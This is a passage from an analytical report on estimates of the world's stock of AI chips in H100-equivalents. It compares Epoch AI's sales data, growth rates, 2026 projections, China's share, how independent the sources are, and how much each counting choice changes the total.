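| 2023 | 1.29 million | 4.6-fold | 1.57 million | 5.6-fold |
| 2024 | 5.2 million | 4.0-fold | 6.7 million | 4.3-fold |
| 2025 | 13.7 million | 2.7-fold | 20.5 million | 3.0-fold |

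Quarterly sales grew 5.9-fold between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, matching the "roughly 6×" surge that Epoch AI reports for 2023. From the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, they grew 2.5-fold a year. The growth rate in the October 2026 series is the same, even though that series also includes sales from 2026.

Epoch AI describes the 3.3-fold rate as growth in capacity but fitted it to quarterly sales, so the rate averages the surge with the slower growth that followed. The 90% confidence interval is 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold.

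Fitting the same kind of trend to the table's figures through September 2025 gives a higher rate, 3.9-fold. Adding the last quarter of 2025 lowers it to 3.4-fold, close to the published figure, but for that quarter the table has only about a month of sales for Nvidia and Google and none for AMD. Using Voronoi's figures for the full quarter gives 3.7-fold. The published rate may therefore be a little low because the fit included a quarter with incomplete data, although Epoch AI may have used an earlier version of the data.

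A change in coverage has the opposite effect and raises the growth rate. AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the table only in 2024, so part of that year's apparent growth comes from counting more companies. Epoch AI did not correct for this because it estimated that these makers accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024. In its table, however, they account for 25% of the capacity sold in the first quarter of that year, or 22% with the lower Trainium2 count. Counting only Nvidia and Google lowers the trend through September 2025 from 3.9-fold to 3.5-fold a year. All these results are within the published confidence interval, so "between three and four times a year" describes the period better than any single figure.

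The 2.3-fold rate in the February 2025 series is lower mainly because that series starts in 2019 and includes older chips. If Nvidia's fleet had followed that trend, it would have been about 760,000 H100e at the end of 2022. The January table starts from zero in 2022 and has only 270,000 by the end of that year. Growth from 270,000 to 4.7 million in two years is 4.2-fold a year. Adding the same 2023 and 2024 sales to a starting stock of 760,000 gives 2.6-fold a year, much closer to the February rate.

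Several other quantities have similar growth rates and are easy to quote by mistake. An earlier Epoch AI newsletter reported that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. That equals 2.5-fold growth a year, the same as the October rate for quarterly additions, but it describes the largest individual machines. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists fourfold annual growth in Anthropic's compute spending and threefold in OpenAI's. None of these rates can be used as the growth rate of the world's fleet. A company, for example, can grow faster than the fleet by taking a larger share of it.

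### Why the stock can triple after sales slow

Growth in the stock depends on how large the year's additions are compared with the stock at the start of the year:

**growth in stock = 1 + additions during the year ÷ opening stock**

The stock triples whenever additions are twice the opening stock. After a boom, the opening stock is still small compared with current sales, so the stock can triple even if sales grow less than threefold. In the following example, sales grow sixfold in the second year and 2.5-fold in each later year.

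| Year | Additions | Growth in additions | Stock | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 6-fold | 7 | 7-fold |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5-fold | 22 | 3.1-fold |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5-fold | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |
| 5 | 93.8 | 2.5-fold | 153.3 | 2.6-fold |

The stock more than triples in the third year, after sales growth has slowed. Its growth rate then falls towards 2.5-fold as the early boom makes up less of the total. The real fleet was at a similar point in 2025, when additions grew 2.7-fold and the stock tripled.

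Forecasts depend on whether the growth rate applies to total capacity or to quarterly additions. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the world's computing capacity to grow about threefold again in 2026, though a footnote gives a range of two to three. Tripling would bring the total to about 61 million H100e and require adding about 41 million, three times as many as in 2025. If quarterly additions instead grew 2.5-fold a year, the world would add about 33 million and the total would grow 2.6-fold.

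### The total in 2026

Epoch AI updated its sales data in November 2026, but its most recent written world total appears to be the 20 million for the end of 2025. An analyst can estimate later totals by assuming that quarterly additions kept growing from 4.5 million at a rate of 2.5-fold a year, or about 26% a quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | H100e added | Total H100e sold |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.7 million | 26 million |
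| Second | 7.1 million | 33 million |
| Third | 9.0 million | 42 million |
| Fourth | 11.3 million | 54 million |

The result for the end of September does not depend much on the growth rate. If additions had only doubled each year, the total would still have reached 40 million. Epoch AI reported in November that 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Applying that growth to the 16 million H100e sold by September 2025 gives a similar total of 41 or 42 million a year later, assuming the 2.6-fold figure refers to the stock and to roughly those twelve months.

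Nvidia's accounts suggest a slightly lower total than the projection. Its revenue for the quarter to April 2026 implies 1.4 million chips, or about 3.5 million H100e, while the projection implies about 4 million H100e if Nvidia kept its share of sales from late 2025. A reasonable estimate is therefore about 40 million H100e sold by the end of September 2026, of which about 33 million would have been running if chips took three months to install.

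Scaling up the late-November data-centre census to account for its estimated 46% coverage gives a running fleet of 26 million to 37 million H100e. But the coverage estimate is very uncertain and comes from the same sales data as the projection, so this result can't settle whether the projection is too high.

### How much evidence is independent of Epoch AI

Many apparently separate sources repeat the same estimates. The Decoder attributed the January total to Epoch AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) combined Epoch AI's data with its staff's calculations to compare AI clusters in different countries. Voronoi's graphic defines an H100e in almost the same words as Epoch AI, and its Huawei figure of 132,000 matches the one in Epoch AI's table for each quarter of 2025. The graphic almost certainly uses Epoch AI's data too, so its agreement with the 20 million total confirms only the arithmetic.

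Commercial research firms model chip shipments themselves, but the parts they publish cover only particular makers, and Epoch AI already uses many of them. Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for server prices and Huawei's output, and it took the timing of Amazon's production from an image of a SemiAnalysis chart. It checks its count of Cambricon's 2024 chips against IDC figures. Because Epoch AI's world total is partly based on these firms' estimates, comparing it with them is a weak test of the total.

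Even a single maker's total can be hard to interpret. Omdia's public estimate is that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024, with no breakdown by model. The high estimate of 1 million older chips is based on that figure, while the low estimate of 200,000 comes from SemiAnalysis. The two estimates differ by only about 150,000 H100e, less than 1% of the world total.

The chipmakers' own counts are the strongest outside evidence. Nvidia has given totals for its Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China, and Amazon has given one for Trainium2. These counts cover about two thirds of the 17.3 million H100e in the corrected January table. Nvidia's count is about 0.9 million H100e higher than Epoch AI's estimate for the same chips, and Amazon's led to a large cut in the Trainium2 estimate. No maker has given a comparable count for the remaining third, which includes all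 of Google's TPUs.

Spending offers a rough check on the growth rate. According to Epoch AI, the largest cloud companies have been increasing capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that the capacity bought each year grows about 2.2-fold (1.7 × 1.3). That is somewhat below the 2.5-fold and 2.7-fold growth in the sales data. The gap may arise because capital expenditure also covers buildings and other equipment, and because chip performance per dollar improved unusually fast as buyers moved to Blackwell.

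No published world total is therefore fully independent of Epoch AI's inputs. The separate evidence tests individual makers or the overall growth rate.

### China's total

Much of China's capacity is hidden, so a count of visible systems gives a far lower figure than one based on chip supply. The Federal Reserve calls its Chinese figures lower bounds because they include only verified systems. It leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters because so little information is available.

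The 10% of world compute that Epoch AI assigns to China includes chips that China makes itself. If the world total is 20 million H100e, China's share would be about 2 million. Adding up Epoch AI's separate estimates for each source of chips gives a similar result.

| Source of chips | H100e through 2025 |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 710,000 |
| Smuggling | 660,000 |
| Nvidia's H20 | 220,000 |
| Nvidia's A800 and H800 | 150,000 |
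| Cambricon | 35,000 |
| Total | about 1.8 million |

The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia made for China. China's total would be 1.4 million with the low estimate for smuggling and 2.7 million with the high estimate. The world total would be the same in either case, because Nvidia's sales already include smuggled chips. A higher total for China would therefore mean lower estimates for other countries.

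Chinese government statistics and IDC's figures for China give AI capacity in 16-bit FLOP/s. One exaFLOP/s, or a million trillion operations per second, equals about 1,010 H100e in 16-bit arithmetic. The 1.8 million H100e in the table therefore come to about 1,800 exaFLOP/s, or 1,100 without the smuggled chips. The lower figure is better for comparison with an official survey, because owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to report them.

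### Earlier and partial counts

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published before Epoch AI's all-maker series, started from a world stock of 10 million H100e and projected growth of about 2.2-fold a year, to 100 million by the end of 2027. Those figures imply a starting date in early 2025. The starting stock was close to the total in the sales data, which was about 9.3 million at the end of March 2025. The forecast's path reaches about 20 million at the end of 2025 and 45 million at the end of 2026, the latter below the 54 million in the projection above.

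Epoch AI's unit estimates add up to roughly 13 million chips by March 2025, near the top of the range that Pilz and colleagues used for world production. The comparison is rough because the two counts may cover different makers or years.

Lists of named clusters can miss old chips as well as new ones. Air Street Press counted only 41,208 A100s, or about one for every 11 Hoppers. Epoch AI's sales data since 2022 include about one A100 for every six Hoppers, counting Nvidia's China versions of both. Owners may have retired some A100s, but many are probably in older or smaller clusters that nobody announced.

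Counts by company are also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading AI developers used in December 2025.

| Developer | H100e used | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 million to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 million to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 million to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 million to 1.64 million |
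| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 million to 0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the running fleet if chips took one quarter to install, or 51% if they took two. The rest was used by many others, from smaller AI developers to social networks running recommendation systems, and no company-by-company count comes close to covering them.

Which chips to count toward each developer's total is also debatable. OpenAI's figure excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that including them would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and by 50% at most. A forecaster would want to include these chips when estimating how widely people use OpenAI's models, but not when estimating how much computing power OpenAI can devote to research.

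### Which disagreements matter most

The table below ranks the choices and disputes by how much each changes the world total. The rows start from the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, except those on number formats and on Nvidia's count, which start from the 17.3 million in the corrected January table.

| Change to the estimate | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Use 4-bit speeds for chips that have them | +51% |
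| Count only running chips, with a six-month delay | −40% |
| Count only Nvidia | −33% |
| Stop three months earlier | −22% |
| Count only running chips, with a three-month delay | −20% |
| Assume half of all operations use 4 bits where possible | +15% |
| Add makers that Epoch AI leaves out | up to +11% |
| Assume Nvidia's average prices were 10% lower | +7% |
| Use Nvidia's own Hopper and Blackwell counts | +5% |
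| Restore the old Trainium2 estimate | +4% |
| Use the US Commerce Department's figure for Huawei in 2025 | −2% |
| Retire every chip after three years | −1% |
| Use 16-bit speeds instead of 8-bit | less than 1% |

The five largest effects on a published total come from deciding what to count. Two analysts could agree on every chip sale and still publish totals that differ by a factor of two, because one counts all chips sold and the other counts only Nvidia chips that are running. Clear labels would remove most of that difference. Better evidence is most needed on the installation delay, because analysts who agree to count only running chips can still differ by 4 million H100e.

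Omitted chip makers could be the largest source of disagreement over how many chips exist. Epoch AI thinks their chips probably make up less than 10% of the world's stock, so including them would raise the counted total by less than about 11%. Even that limit is generous, because the few public figures are small. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each with specifications roughly equal to an H100's. Meeting that target would have added about 1% to the world total, and Intel probably fell short. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has published little about its Maia chips.

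Nvidia's prices are a more serious source of error because Nvidia makes up two thirds of the total. A 10% error in those prices would change the world estimate more than the Trainium2 correction did, even though that correction nearly halved Amazon's count. The disputes over Huawei are just as large in percentage terms, but they matter much more for estimates of China than for the world total, which they hardly affect.

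Retirement has a small effect because chips from 2022 account for only 1.4% of all sales by the end of 2025. The sales table also leaves out chips from before 2022. If the February 2025 trend held, Nvidia's fleet at the end of 2021 was about 330,000 H100e, or 1.6% of the later total. Leaving out these older chips roughly offsets leaving out retirements.

These choices rank differently in their effect on growth rates. The choice of weight matters most for the latest year, when agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold and 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. The choice of period can matter even more, because sales grew 5.9-fold in the year to late 2023 but have grown about 2.5-fold a year since early 2024. Measuring the stock instead of the flow raised the 2025 growth figure only from 2.7-fold to 3-fold.
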